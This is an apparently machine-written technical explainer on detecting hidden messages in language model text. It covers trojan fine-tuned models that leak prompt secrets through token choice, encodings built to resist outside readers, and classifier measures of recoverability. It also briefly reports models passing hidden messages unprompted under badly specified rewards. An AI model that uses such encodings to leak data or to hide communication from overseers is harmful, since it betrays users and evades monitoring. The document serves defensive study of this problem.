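# Detecting hidden messages in language model outputs: classifier-based measures of recoverability and their limits

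## How a model's text can carry a hidden message, and what a defender can observe

Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that nobody but the intended receiver suspects it is there. With encryption, anyone can see that a message exists, but only someone with the key can read it. People have hidden messages in letters since antiquity, and more recently in images, audio and video. Large language models have made plain text a convenient carrier because they can phrase a reply in thousands of acceptable ways, and the choice of phrasing can encode a secret. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 for detecting them.

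If a company runs a model on confidential documents and publishes the output, the text could leak a password even though the password never appears in it. The *secret* is the information that leaks, such as a four-letter password in the prompt. The *payload* is the string of bits that represents the secret in the text. The *encoding* is the rule that turns the secret into bits and the bits into word choices, and the *key* is the part of the encoding that the intended receiver knows and the defender does not. A defender can test a text for signs of a payload, which is called *steganalysis*. The payload's *recoverability* is how well an outsider without the key could read it.

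### Why fluent text has room for a message

A language model writes in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes word fragments or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce, roughly 128,000 of them in recent Llama models. At each step the model computes a score $l_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

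$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j)}$$

Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This random draw is called sampling.

Most prompts have many likely and sensible continuations. A reply to a question about boat slips can open with "I'd be happy to", "Sure" or "A harbor", and no reader could say which was the right one. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trace the vulnerability to this freedom. If the choice among acceptable tokens is arbitrary, someone can make it depend on a secret and the text will still read well.

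Entropy measures how much freedom there is in choosing each token. For a set of probabilities $p_i$, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. If a model has only four tokens, "cat", "dog", "run" and "jump", with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at every step, the entropy is 1.75 bits per token. It would be 2 bits if all four were equally likely. It would be zero if "cat" were certain, and the text could then carry no hidden message. Entropy is also the most bits per token that a sender can hide on average without changing how often the tokens appear.

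### The prisoners' problem

The standard example of hidden communication is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1984. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages but reads every one, and will stop the exchange if anything looks suspicious. The prisoners must therefore write messages that look innocent but carry the plan. One prisoner is the sender, the other is the receiver, and the warden is the defender.

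Simmons later explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that his own hidden channel used the extra bits that prove who sent a message, rather than word choice. The prisoners could use some of these bits to carry hidden content, but doing so weakened the proof of authorship. The same principle applies to language models, where the arbitrary choice among likely tokens replaces the authentication bits.

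A toy example from Westphal and colleagues shows how text can carry a hidden message. The tokens "cat" and "dog" go in one *bucket*, which stands for the bit 1, and "run" and "jump" go in another, which stands for 0. To send the bits 1, 0, the sender picks any token from the first bucket, then any token from the second, so "cat run" and "dog jump" both carry the same message. The receiver recovers the bits using a key, which lists the tokens in each bucket. The warden sees the same words but doesn't have the key.

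### TrojanStego: the encoding moves into the weights

Earlier work on language models mostly assumed that the sender and receiver cooperate and that both control the software that draws the tokens. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario with no willing sender. An attacker fine-tunes a public model, training it further on new examples, until whatever it writes contains hidden secrets taken from its prompt. The attacker then uploads the model as a useful tool, for example for summarizing reports. A company downloads it, runs it on internal documents and publishes the output. The company is the sender in Simmons's terms, but it does not know that the message exists. The attacker needs only the published text to recover the secrets.

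A model of this kind is a *trojan model*, and the same model before the malicious fine-tuning is its *base model*. In the encoding that Meier and colleagues used, a four-letter secret becomes 32 bits in ASCII, the standard computer code that gives every letter eight bits. Every token in a model's vocabulary has an identification number, which stands for 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd.

One example hides the letters "os" in an answer about boat slips. The sixteen tokens that carry the message are "A harbor with a sail boat, nice! Getting an harbor boat slip for your". "A" is token 32, which is even and gives 0, and "harbor" is token 57511, which is odd and gives 1. The sixteen parities spell 01101111 01110011, the ASCII codes for "o" and "s". The encoding also left a visible grammatical error, "an harbor" where "a harbor" would be correct. That position had to encode a 1, so the text uses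 "an" (token 459, odd) instead of "a" (token 264, even).

The attacker cares most about the *exact-match rate*, the share of outputs from which the receiver reads every payload bit correctly. In *TrojanStego*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model achieved a rate of 87.4% on prompts it had seen in training, paired with new secrets, and 56.1% on prompts it had not seen. The abstract, however, describes the 87% as a result for held-out prompts. Mistral's Ministral 8B achieved 78.0% on seen prompts and 59.7% on unseen ones. Westphal and colleagues later trained the same odd-even scheme on similar data, using a slightly newer Llama, and measured 41% for Llama and 63% for Ministral on held-out pairs of prompt and secret. These results are much closer to *TrojanStego*'s figures for unseen prompts, which are probably the better guide to how the scheme would perform outside the laboratory.

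Accuracy was much higher for single bits than for whole secrets, because one wrong bit in 32 is enough to prevent an exact match. Llama got 97.1% of bits right even on unseen prompts. If errors were independent, that rate would produce only about 39% exact matches. The actual figure is higher, so the errors must be concentrated in some outputs. An attacker who can collect several outputs with the same secret can take a majority vote on each bit. With three outputs, the fully fine-tuned Llama reached 100% and Ministral 97%.

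Human annotators could usually identify the outputs of the 2025 trojan models. Meier and colleagues showed annotators individual texts, half of them from trojan models, and the majority vote of three annotators was right about 80% of the time. When annotators saw a clean and a trojan output side by side, they picked the trojan correctly in 91% of cases for Llama and 86% for Ministral. They could recognize trojan outputs by odd spellings and capital letters, which appeared where the natural token was in the wrong bucket. These results are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that the models "can evade human detection", though the annotators, unlike an ordinary reader, knew what to look for.

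The channel was also fragile. Fine-tuning on about 1,500 clean examples cut the share of correct bits from 96% to 65% and left no exact matches, and after 7,000 examples the receiver's accuracy fell to chance. Paraphrasing also broke the channel, since each replaced token has an even chance of flipping its bit and an inserted word shifts every bit after it. Anyone who learned that parity encoded the bits could read the payload, so its recoverability was as high as possible. Westphal and colleagues worked on fixing this last weakness, then asked what a defender could still detect.

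### Who does the encoding, and what the defender holds

Hidden messages can get into a model's text by three routes, and a detector that suits one may be useless against another.

In the oldest arrangement, *a sender controls the sampling* of an ordinary model, using separate software to steer the choice of each token. Yan and colleagues describe the usual procedure. The sender and receiver run the same model on the same prompt, so both see the same probabilities at every step, and they share a rule that links candidate tokens to bits. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) is a recent example that uses a fixed rule based on next-token probabilities. Inspecting the model's weights won't reveal the scheme, because the model is unchanged. Some methods in the survey also preserve the model's probabilities exactly at each step.

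In *a trojan model*, the weights encode the hidden message, and the person who runs the model uses standard software. In the lay summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal and colleagues describe a bank or hospital that downloads an open model and disconnects it from the internet to keep private data in. The isolation does not protect that data if staff then publish the model's text. The defender is still in a strong position, because the suspect model is on the defender's own machine.

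Lastly, *a model may devise an encoding itself*, either because someone asked it to hide a message or of its own accord. In October 2026, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026), in *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in drawings using a method of its choice. In 33 of the drawings, it used the heights of buildings or other objects to represent letters. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, found similar improvisation in text. They gave three models a rule for turning a message into symbols, without always specifying how the symbols should appear in the text. Some outputs encoded binary digits by whether each word had an odd or even number of letters.

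There is less evidence that models hide messages without being asked. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2025) reports that badly specified training rewards led models to pass hidden messages without anyone intending it. Karpov et al. (2025), in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, tested models both with and without a prompt to hide something and judged their abilities rudimentary. Those models were from early 2025, and the drawings from Fable 5.1 suggest that this judgment is now out of date.

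What the defender has to work with differs accordingly.

| | Outputs | Outputs with known secrets | Weights | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender controls the sampling | Yes | Only if the defender gets hold of the sender's software | Often, if the sender uses a public model, but they are clean | The model in use is its own base model |
| Trojan model | Yes | Yes, by putting invented secrets into prompts | Yes, for anyone who runs the model locally | Only if the defender can identify the public model the attacker started from |
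| Model devises the encoding | Yes | Yes in tests that supply the message; no if the model hides something unasked | For the developer, or for anyone if the weights are public | Perhaps an earlier version, with no guarantee that it is clean |

A defender who has only the model's outputs can test only whether the text looks odd. One who also knows the secrets hidden in those outputs can learn much more by training a program to find the link between the two. With the model's weights, the defender can also search its internal activations using a *probe*, a small model trained to predict the secret from them. A base model provides a baseline for normal behavior. Meier and colleagues note that someone with the original weights could compare a suspect model's word choices with the original model's probabilities, but add that nobody would think to do this without already being suspicious.

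Westphal and colleagues assume a defender who can inspect and query the model and lacks only the key. This assumption fits the bank that downloaded its model, but a customer who uses a model through a company's interface has much less access.

### Present, readable, received

A defender might want to know whether a payload is present, whether an outsider can read it, and whether the intended receiver can read it. The answers can differ in practice, though the questions are easy to confuse.

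Annotators in the *TrojanStego* study flagged most of the trojan texts because of their clumsy spelling. This was good evidence that the texts hid something, but the annotators could not have read any of the hidden message. Westphal and colleagues regard such evidence as indirect, because fine-tuning for harmless purposes also changes how a model writes. Reading the hidden message directly proves that the model is leaking information.

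Tailor and colleagues show that a text can contain a hidden message even when the receiver fails to decode it. They collected 7,200 texts from three models instructed to hide a message, asked a model to decode each text, and separately ran a fixed program that tried a list of known extraction methods. In 168 cases, the program reconstructed the message and the decoding model did not. An evaluator who looked only at the decoding model's answers would have wrongly recorded these texts as failed attempts to hide a message. The program can also miss messages, since it tries only the methods on its list.

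A correct answer from the receiver doesn't prove that it decoded every letter of the hidden message. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message changed by one letter, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message in 44 cases and the edited one in four. Presumably it was inferring a plausible word from partial evidence.

An outsider can sometimes read a hidden message without a key. Loupia (2026) reported in *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered 44 of the 50 drawings in which Fable 5.1 had hidden a message, though nobody had agreed on a scheme with it beforehand. An encoding that one model tends to use may be easy for another to decode, which helps defenders, at least while models mostly use simple schemes such as encoding by height.

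### The measures

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases. Its *accuracy on held-out data* is the share of cases it sorts correctly among those it did not see in training. Westphal and colleagues train on 80% of the outputs and test on the other 20%. The result depends on what is new in the test set. The fall from 87.4% to 56.1% in *TrojanStego* came from new prompts, and a test with only new secrets would not have shown it.

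Accuracy also needs a baseline, and for the bits of lowercase ASCII text that baseline is above 50%. The code of every lowercase letter begins with 011, so three of every eight bits never vary. For random four-letter secrets, a classifier that ignores the text and always predicts the most common value at each position gets about 71% of the payload bits right. The encoding is redundant, so the 32-bit payload contains only 18.8 bits of entropy.

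The *false-positive rate* is the share of clean cases that a detector flags. If it flags 3 of 100 clean texts, the rate is 3%. Accuracy alone does not determine this rate. A detector that is 79% accurate on 100 clean and 100 payload-carrying texts makes 42 mistakes, so its false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 42%.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold for raising an alarm. *AUROC* does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a random payload-carrying case scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose three payload-carrying texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. The side-by-side test with human annotators measured something very similar, except that both texts in a pair answered the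 same prompt.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the payload bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token's bucket reveals 1 bit if the token always lands in the matching bucket, about 0.53 bits if it does so nine times out of ten, and 0 bits if the token is independent of the payload. A classifier may miss most of this information, so its accuracy doesn't measure how much the channel carries.

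The last two measures compare a suspect model with a normal one. *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a set of probabilities $Q$ has moved from a reference set $P$:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

In the four-token model, "cat" and "dog" normally have a combined probability of 3/4. A sender encoding random bits chooses from their bucket only half the time, so the four probabilities shift from 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 to 1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/4. The divergence is about 0.21 bits per token, where zero would mean no change. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, so Westphal and colleagues average the two directions.

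*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a model. It is 2 raised to the average of $-\log_2 p$ over the tokens of the text. Under the four-token model, the tokens of "cat run" have probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. Text sampled freely from the model averages 1.75 bits, a perplexity of about 3.4. Westphal and colleagues use the base model to score text written by the fine-tuned model, so a high value means that the base model would have been unlikely to produce the text. A defender who cannot identify the base model has to score the text with another model, and part of the perplexity then comes from the difference between the two models.

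## How to measure whether an outsider can read the payload

An outsider without the key can still try to work out an encoding from examples. Given many texts and the secret hidden in each, a program may learn the rule that connects them. Westphal and colleagues use this idea to measure recoverability by training classifiers that do not have the key and taking the accuracy of the best one.

### The two scores

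The outsider has to turn tokens into bits and then bits into the secret, so there is a score for each step. The first score is for the bits:

$$R_{\text{bucket}} = \max_{h}\ \text{Acc}(h(O), \mathbf{b})$$

The second score is for the secret:

$$R_{\text{secret}} = \max_{h,\, g}\ \text{Acc}(g(h(O)), S)$$

Here $S$ is the secret, $\mathbf{b}$ is the payload, and $O$ is the sequence of output tokens that carry the payload's bits, one per token. A four-letter secret takes 32 tokens, or 128 in the experiments where the text repeats the payload four times. The classifier $h$ predicts the bits from the tokens, and $g$ maps the predicted bits to a secret. Acc is accuracy, and max takes the highest accuracy among all the classifiers the tester is willing to try, none of which has the key.

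$R_{\text{bucket}}$ is the *bucket recoverability* and $R_{\text{secret}}$ the *secret recoverability*. Since $g$ sees only the bits that $h$ predicted, mistakes by $h$ carry over to $g$. Westphal and colleagues call an encoding unrecoverable if bucket recoverability is close to 50% and secret recoverability is negligible. In practice the maximum covers only the few classifiers that somebody has trained, so a low score may just mean those classifiers were too weak.

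Even without the key, training the classifiers takes information that an outsider may lack, because the training examples are labeled with the correct payload bits. Writing those labels requires knowing how the encoding converts letters to bits. The researchers who designed the encoding know this, but a bank investigating a suspicious model knows only the secrets it put into the prompts. It would have to guess the letter code, starting with ASCII as the obvious candidate, or train a classifier to predict letters directly from tokens.

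### Why reading a payload is strong evidence

An anomaly score measures how far a text departs from normal text, so its accuracy depends on how well the tester knows what normal text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that classical definitions of steganography, and the detection methods based on them, require a known reference distribution of clean signals. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model usually has no such reference.

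A recoverability test works without a model of normal text because the tester draws the secrets at random, so only the prompt connects a secret to an output. If a classifier predicts the secrets behind new outputs more often than chance allows, the text must contain information about them. Luck is easy to rule out when the classifier predicts whole secrets. A random guess at a four-letter secret has a 1 in 456,976 chance of being right, so two correct guesses in 100 outputs would happen by luck about once in 42 million tests.

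The remaining innocent explanation is that the model mentions the secret openly, for example by repeating the password back to the user. This is a leak but not a hidden message, so the tester can remove such outputs before training the classifiers.

### The procedure

Westphal and colleagues measure both scores as follows:

1. Put random secrets into prompts and collect the model's outputs.
2. Use 80% of the outputs for training and keep 20% for testing.
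3. Train four classifiers to predict the payload bits. Two are XGBoost programs and two are small neural networks. One of each kind receives the token numbers, and the other receives the token embeddings.
4. Take the best accuracy on the test outputs. This is the bucket recoverability.
5. Feed the predicted bits to two more classifiers, again an XGBoost program and a neural network, which name the four letters. The better result is the secret recoverability.
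6. Repeat everything with three random seeds, which change the split and the classifiers' starting values.

XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The neural networks are two-layer perceptrons (MLPs), with 256 hidden units for the bits and 128 for the letters. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and in Llama 8B each list has 4,096 numbers. Westphal and colleagues use principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to 50 numbers, which keeps the directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings vary most. For a 32-token payload, a classifier receives 1,600 numbers per output.

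Token IDs and embeddings suit different encodings. If the buckets depend on whether a token's ID is odd or even, a classifier can work out the bucket from the ID, but the embedding is little help. If the buckets depend on meaning, embeddings are more useful, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings but often unrelated IDs.

The letter classifiers choose among 26 options for each of the four letters. A classifier that chose among whole secrets would need 456,976 options, and it could not learn to predict a secret that was missing from its training examples.

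Saving the outputs as text rather than token numbers can spoil the test, because converting text back into tokens does not always give the original ones. Westphal and colleagues converted Wikipedia passages into Llama tokens, back into text and into tokens again, and the token number switched between odd and even at 7.3% of positions. If such changes were independent, an outsider who knew the odd-even rule would read all 32 bits correctly only about 9% of the time. The rate was only 0.015% on a set of ordinary instructions, so the problem depends heavily on the kind of text. A tester who runs the model locally can avoid it by saving the token numbers.

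A trojan model may also encode a secret only when the prompt presents it in a way that resembles the training prompts. Meier and colleagues trained their models on prompts that introduced the secret with the word "Key". Changing this to "Password" or "Secret" made little difference, so a tester does not have to guess the exact word. But when they placed the secret in the middle of a long text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%.

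### What counts as chance

A random guess is right 50% of the time for one bit, 3.8% of the time (1 in 26) for one letter, and 1 time in 456,976 for a four-letter secret. Secret recoverability is defined in terms of whole secrets, but the classifiers predict one letter at a time, so anyone who reports a score should say which of the two it counts. A score of 4% would be no better than guessing for single letters, but about 18,000 times better than guessing for whole four-letter secrets.

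For the bits of lowercase ASCII, the baseline is 71% rather than 50%. Meier and colleagues measured the same 71% for secrets in long texts. They call it "still a high rate", but a model that ignored the secret and encoded four random letters would score about 69%, so the result is weak evidence that anything leaked.

The letter code that Westphal and colleagues designed does have a 50% baseline, because for every bit, 13 letters give a 1 and the other 13 give a 0. A bucket recoverability of 71% would indicate a serious leak with this code but could mean no leak at all with ASCII. A tester can find the right baseline for any code by shuffling the secrets among the outputs and rerunning the whole test, since the classifiers can then learn only the patterns that all secrets share.

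### The scores of the tested encodings

TrojanStego's encoding scores 100% on both measures. XGBoost learned from the token IDs which bit each token carries, and a neural network learned which eight bits stand for which letter. An outsider with labeled examples can therefore learn to read the payload as well as the attacker.

Westphal and colleagues then replaced the buckets, the letter code, or both. Their new buckets depend on a random direction in embedding space. Each token gets a score for how far its embedding lies along this direction, and the median score divides the vocabulary into two halves of about 64,000 tokens. In the four-word toy example, "cat" scores 0.3, "dog" 0.5, "run" −0.2 and "jump" −0.4. The median is 0.05, so "cat" and "dog" stand for 1. A number called a seed determines the direction, and the receiver needs it to reconstruct the buckets. The new letter code works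 the same way, using eight directions to give each letter eight bits.

The paper gives exact scores only for TrojanStego's encoding and plots the others on a graph:

| Letter code | Buckets | Bucket recoverability | Secret recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | Odd and even token numbers | 100% | 100% |
| From embeddings | Odd and even token numbers | About the same | About the same |
| ASCII | From embeddings, with a secret seed | Lower | Lower |
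| From embeddings | From embeddings, with a secret seed | Lower | Lower |

Changing only the letter code does not help the attacker because the code has just 26 entries, and each known secret reveals up to four of them. With random secrets, an outsider who can read the bits would see every letter after about 25 secrets on average. The bucket table has about 128,000 entries, one for each token. When the buckets are based on odd and even numbers, one simple rule covers every token. With the new buckets, the outsider has to learn tokens one by one or infer the hidden direction from the tokens seen so far, and both take many more examples.

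The receiver's exact-match rate rose at the same time, for example from 24% to 43% for a Ministral 8B model that combined ASCII with the new buckets.

The buckets are secret only if the seed is hard to guess. These experiments used 42, a popular default among programmers. A defender who suspected this kind of encoding could have found the seed by trying a few common ones.

Westphal and colleagues also tested a control in which they flipped some payload bits according to a mask computed from the secret itself, and this lowered recoverability too. They wanted to check whether probes could find a secret in the model's activations even when nobody could read it in the text. They say that even the receiver cannot read it, because computing the mask requires the secret, but this seems too strong. A receiver with all the seeds could compute the masked bits for each of the 456,976 possible secrets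 in advance and look up the one that matches the text.

### From bits to secrets

A small change in accuracy per bit can make a large difference to the chance of reading the whole secret. If a reader gets each bit right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 32 right is $p^{32}$. With 97% per bit this gives

$$0.97^{32} \approx 0.38$$

or 38%. With 60% per bit it gives

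$$0.60^{32} \approx 0.00000008$$

or about 8 in 100 million.

The second result understates what an outsider could do. It is 27 times worse than picking four letters at random, because it is calculated as if any 32-bit string could be the secret. An outsider who knows that the secret consists of lowercase ASCII letters can fill in the 12 bits that never vary. If each of the other 20 is right 60% of the time, the chance of reading the secret is $0.60^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. Several outputs with the same secret would help much more. If errors are independent, a majority vote over 85 outputs raises the accuracy per bit from 60% to about 97%.

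Under the formula, when bit accuracy is around 97%, a change of one percentage point changes the exact-match rate by about 12 points. Westphal and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Raising it from 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, to 0.7 cut one Ministral model's bit accuracy only from 97.1% to 96.7%, but its exact-match rate fell from 49.8% to 42.0%.

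Real errors are not independent, however, as the *TrojanStego* results suggested. Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained trojan versions of five models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and reported both rates for each in *Now You (Still) See Me*. The table compares some of the measured exact-match rates, all for a receiver who has the key, with the formula's predictions.

| Model | Source | Bits correct | Exact match predicted | Exact match measured |
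|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, familiar prompts | Meier and colleagues | 99.2% | 77% | 87.4% |
| Ministral 8B, new prompts | Meier and colleagues | 92.1% | 7% | 59.7% |
| Ministral 8B, odd-even buckets | Westphal and colleagues, *Hide and Seek* | 95.3% | 21% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Westphal and colleagues, *Now You (Still) See Me* | 96.8% | 35% | 40.0% |

The measured rate is higher in every row, and errors cluster most clearly for Ministral on new prompts. About 60% of its outputs had no errors, so roughly one bit in five was wrong in the rest. The model may lose track of its position partway through the payload and get many of the later bits wrong.

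Without the assumption that bit errors are independent, bit accuracy is a poor guide to how many whole secrets a reader can recover. If 97% of bits are correct, the exact-match rate could be as low as 4%, if almost every output has one error, or as high as 97%, if all the errors are in a few outputs. Tests of recoverability should therefore count exact matches directly instead of calculating them from bit accuracy.

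The exact-match rate can't be higher than the bit accuracy, since every bit is correct in an output that matches exactly. Readers can use this to check published numbers. An appendix to *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* lists 56.7% exact matches and 53.1% bit accuracy for a fully fine-tuned Ministral with the new letter code and buckets, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

### Two readers, one word

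Papers in this field use "recovery" and "recoverability" for both the receiver and the outsider. The abstract of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* has both uses in one sentence, where exact secret recovery (the attacker's success) goes up and payload recoverability (the defender's success) goes down. Someone who saw only that recovery had risen from 24% to 43% might think defenders had become better at reading the payload, when the new encoding had made it harder for them.

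| Source | Wording | Who reads the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Meier and colleagues | "recover the secret" | The receiver |
| Westphal and colleagues, *Hide and Seek* | "exact secret recovery" | The receiver |
| Westphal and colleagues, *Hide and Seek* | "payload recoverability" | An outsider without the key |
| Westphal and colleagues, *Now You (Still) See Me* | "exact-match secret recovery" | The receiver |
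| Westphal and colleagues, *Now You (Still) See Me* | "recoverability" | Anyone who knows the whole encoding |

Confusing the outsider with the receiver also makes some results look impossible. TrojanStego's encoding has a secret recoverability of 100%, yet on new prompts the receiver got only 56.1% of secrets from Llama, and an outsider cannot normally learn more from a text than a receiver who has the key. The gap arises because a trojan model sometimes picks a token from the wrong bucket. The text then no longer matches the secret in the prompt, and this counts as an error in the receiver's rate. A classifier can reach 100% only on text without such mistakes, or if the tester compares its answers with what the tokens actually carry. The 100% therefore describes the encoding, and an outsider who had learned it perfectly would read about 56% of that Llama model's secrets, the same as the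 receiver.

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, recoverability is a mathematical condition that doesn't involve classifiers:

$$H(S \mid Y) \le \delta$$

$Y$ is the output text, and $H(S \mid Y)$ is the remaining uncertainty about the secret, in bits, for someone who has read the text and knows exactly how the model encodes secrets. The condition requires this uncertainty to be at most a small allowance $\delta$. Any reliable channel meets it, because otherwise the receiver could not read the secret. A text can therefore be fully recoverable in this sense even if every classifier without the key does no better than chance.

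## What a low recoverability score does not prove

A low recoverability score shows only that the classifiers tested could not read the payload with the examples they had. It is weaker evidence than a high score, which proves that an outsider can read the payload, because a classifier has done so without the key.

### Why the score is only a lower bound

Imagine a reader without the key who has unlimited labeled outputs and unlimited computing power, and call this reader's accuracy $A^*$. Apart from luck in the test set, no classifier can beat it:

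$$R_{\text{measured}} \le A^*$$

If the key stays the same across outputs, the ideal reader would eventually learn everything the receiver knows, so $A^*$ is at least as high as the receiver's accuracy. When a working channel with a fixed key scores low, the classifier therefore had too little data or computing power to recover information that is still in the text.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, use classifiers in a similar way to measure how much a computer system leaks about its secret inputs. They call the ideal reader's error, $1 - A^*$, the Bayes risk. Some classifiers are guaranteed to approach this error as the number of examples grows, but none is guaranteed to be close after any particular number. This is because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible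 relation between inputs and outputs. Cherubin and colleagues therefore advise running several methods and using the one that converges fastest.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive a similar bound for mutual information. They wanted to know how much a language model's internal representations reveal about grammar, but the inequality applies equally to a secret $S$ and an output $O$:

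$$I(S;O) \ge H(S) - H_q(S \mid O)$$

$H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the secret before anyone reads the output. $H_q$ is the average of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true secret. A better classifier has a lower $H_q$, which tightens the bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best-performing classifier, however complex it is.

### How a readable payload can score low

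The most obvious cause of a misleadingly low score is too few examples. Cherubin and colleagues simulated a system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs. A method that counted which secrets went with which outputs needed 35,016 examples to converge, while a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assumes that similar outputs come from the same secret, needed 333. Before convergence, the counting method can only guess the secret behind an output it has not seen, so a leaky system can look safe. The appendix to *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* gives the split between training and test data but not the number of outputs, which makes the paper's low scores hard to interpret.

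The layout of the input also affects how many examples a classifier needs. Westphal and colleagues gave their classifiers all 32 tokens of an output at once. An ordinary neural network cannot then apply what it learns about a token in position 3 to the same token in position 17, so it has to learn the same bucket rule separately for each position. A classifier that took one token at a time would get 32 examples of the rule from every output.

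Features can hide the signal too. Westphal and colleagues reduced each embedding to 50 numbers, and there is no reason for these to capture the random direction that determines the buckets. The size of the loss is easy to estimate, though *Hide and Seek* does not do so. Suppose the 50 numbers hold a share $f$ of the total variance of the embeddings, and the scores along the hidden direction follow a bell curve. The best accuracy from a linear rule is then about

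$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{f}$$

This gives an accuracy of 60% if $f$ is 10%, and 67% if $f$ is 25%. If the variance were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, $f$ would be 1.2% and the accuracy 53.5%, even with unlimited examples. The 50 numbers still differ from token to token, so a more flexible classifier could memorize each token's bucket, but there would no longer be a simple rule for it to learn.

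Lastly, the classifier may be the wrong kind for the code. In Westphal and colleagues' control, for example, a mask computed from the secret flips some payload bits. The mask cycles through the four letters, so 24 of the 32 bits depend on two letters each and the other eight on only one. For each position, an outsider who can read the masked bits has to find at most two tables of 26 zeros and ones that combine to give the observed bits. A couple of hundred error-free examples should be enough to find them. The outsider could then look up each secret from its masked bits, as a receiver with all the seeds could. General-purpose classifiers don't search for this kind of structure, so they could easily score low on a code that a purpose-built program would break.

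### Fixed buckets can be learned one token at a time

In both papers by Westphal and colleagues, a token never changes its bucket. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal and colleagues kept the model's output embeddings frozen during training to make sure of this. Neither paper draws the consequence, which is that every labeled token reveals its own bucket for good. An outsider could write the buckets down in a table and ignore embeddings altogether. If a share $c$ of the test tokens appeared in the training outputs, and the letter code has a 50% baseline, the table's accuracy is

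$$c + \frac{1-c}{2}$$

because the outsider knows the bucket of every token seen before and guesses at the rest.

A few common tokens make up most of any text, so $c$ rises quickly at first. The estimates below assume a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common token appears a tenth as often as the most common one. They also assume the trojan model always picks from the right bucket.

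| Labeled outputs of 32 tokens | Test tokens seen before | Expected bucket recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 68% |
| 100 | 54% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 95% |

Real text does not follow Zipf's law exactly, and encoding errors would lower the figures a little. Still, a score near 50% after several thousand outputs would point to a poor classifier rather than a strong encoding. Finding the buckets without the seed "requires many samples", as Westphal and colleagues write, but a defender who runs the model locally can generate as many as needed.

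A linear classifier given the full embeddings could eventually do better than the table. A flat boundary separates the two buckets, so what the classifier learned from common tokens would carry over to rare ones.

### The learning curve to plot

A single score cannot show whether more training data would have raised it. A defender should train the same classifiers on, say, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 outputs, test them each time on the same separate set, and plot accuracy against the number of training outputs. If accuracy is still rising at the largest training size, more data would probably raise the score further.

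The graph should also show the lookup table's accuracy, which the defender can calculate from the share of test tokens seen in training. A classifier that scores well below that line is failing to learn something it could have simply memorized. Scoring seen and unseen tokens separately also helps, because accuracy above the baseline on unseen tokens means that the classifier has found a rule, such as one based on odd and even numbers, and not just memorized a list.

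If the curve stays at 50% when 90% of test tokens have appeared in training, the defender can rule out fixed buckets, at least under the letter code used for the labels. Other encodings remain possible, and by the No Free Lunch theorem, a flat curve is not guaranteed to stay flat.

### Small edges add up

Suppose the best classifier gets 60% of payload bits right. Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into an amount of information. If a reader of text $Y$ guesses the value of $X$, which has $|X|$ possible values, and is wrong with probability $p_e$, then

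$$H(p_e) + p_e \log_2(|X|-1) \ge H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(p_e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p_e$. The left side is the most information it could take, on average, to correct the reader, first by saying whether the guess was wrong and then by naming the right value. For a single bit there is only one other value, so the second term is zero. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the token must reveal at least $1 - H(0.4)$, or about 0.03 bits.

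A message with a low recoverability score may reveal much more than the minimum amount of information needed to achieve that score. For example, an outsider who can look up the hidden bit for 20% of the tokens, and guesses the rest, gets 60% of the bits right on average. Because this outsider knows which bits are certain, the tokens reveal an average of 0.2 bits each, about seven times the minimum needed for 60% accuracy.

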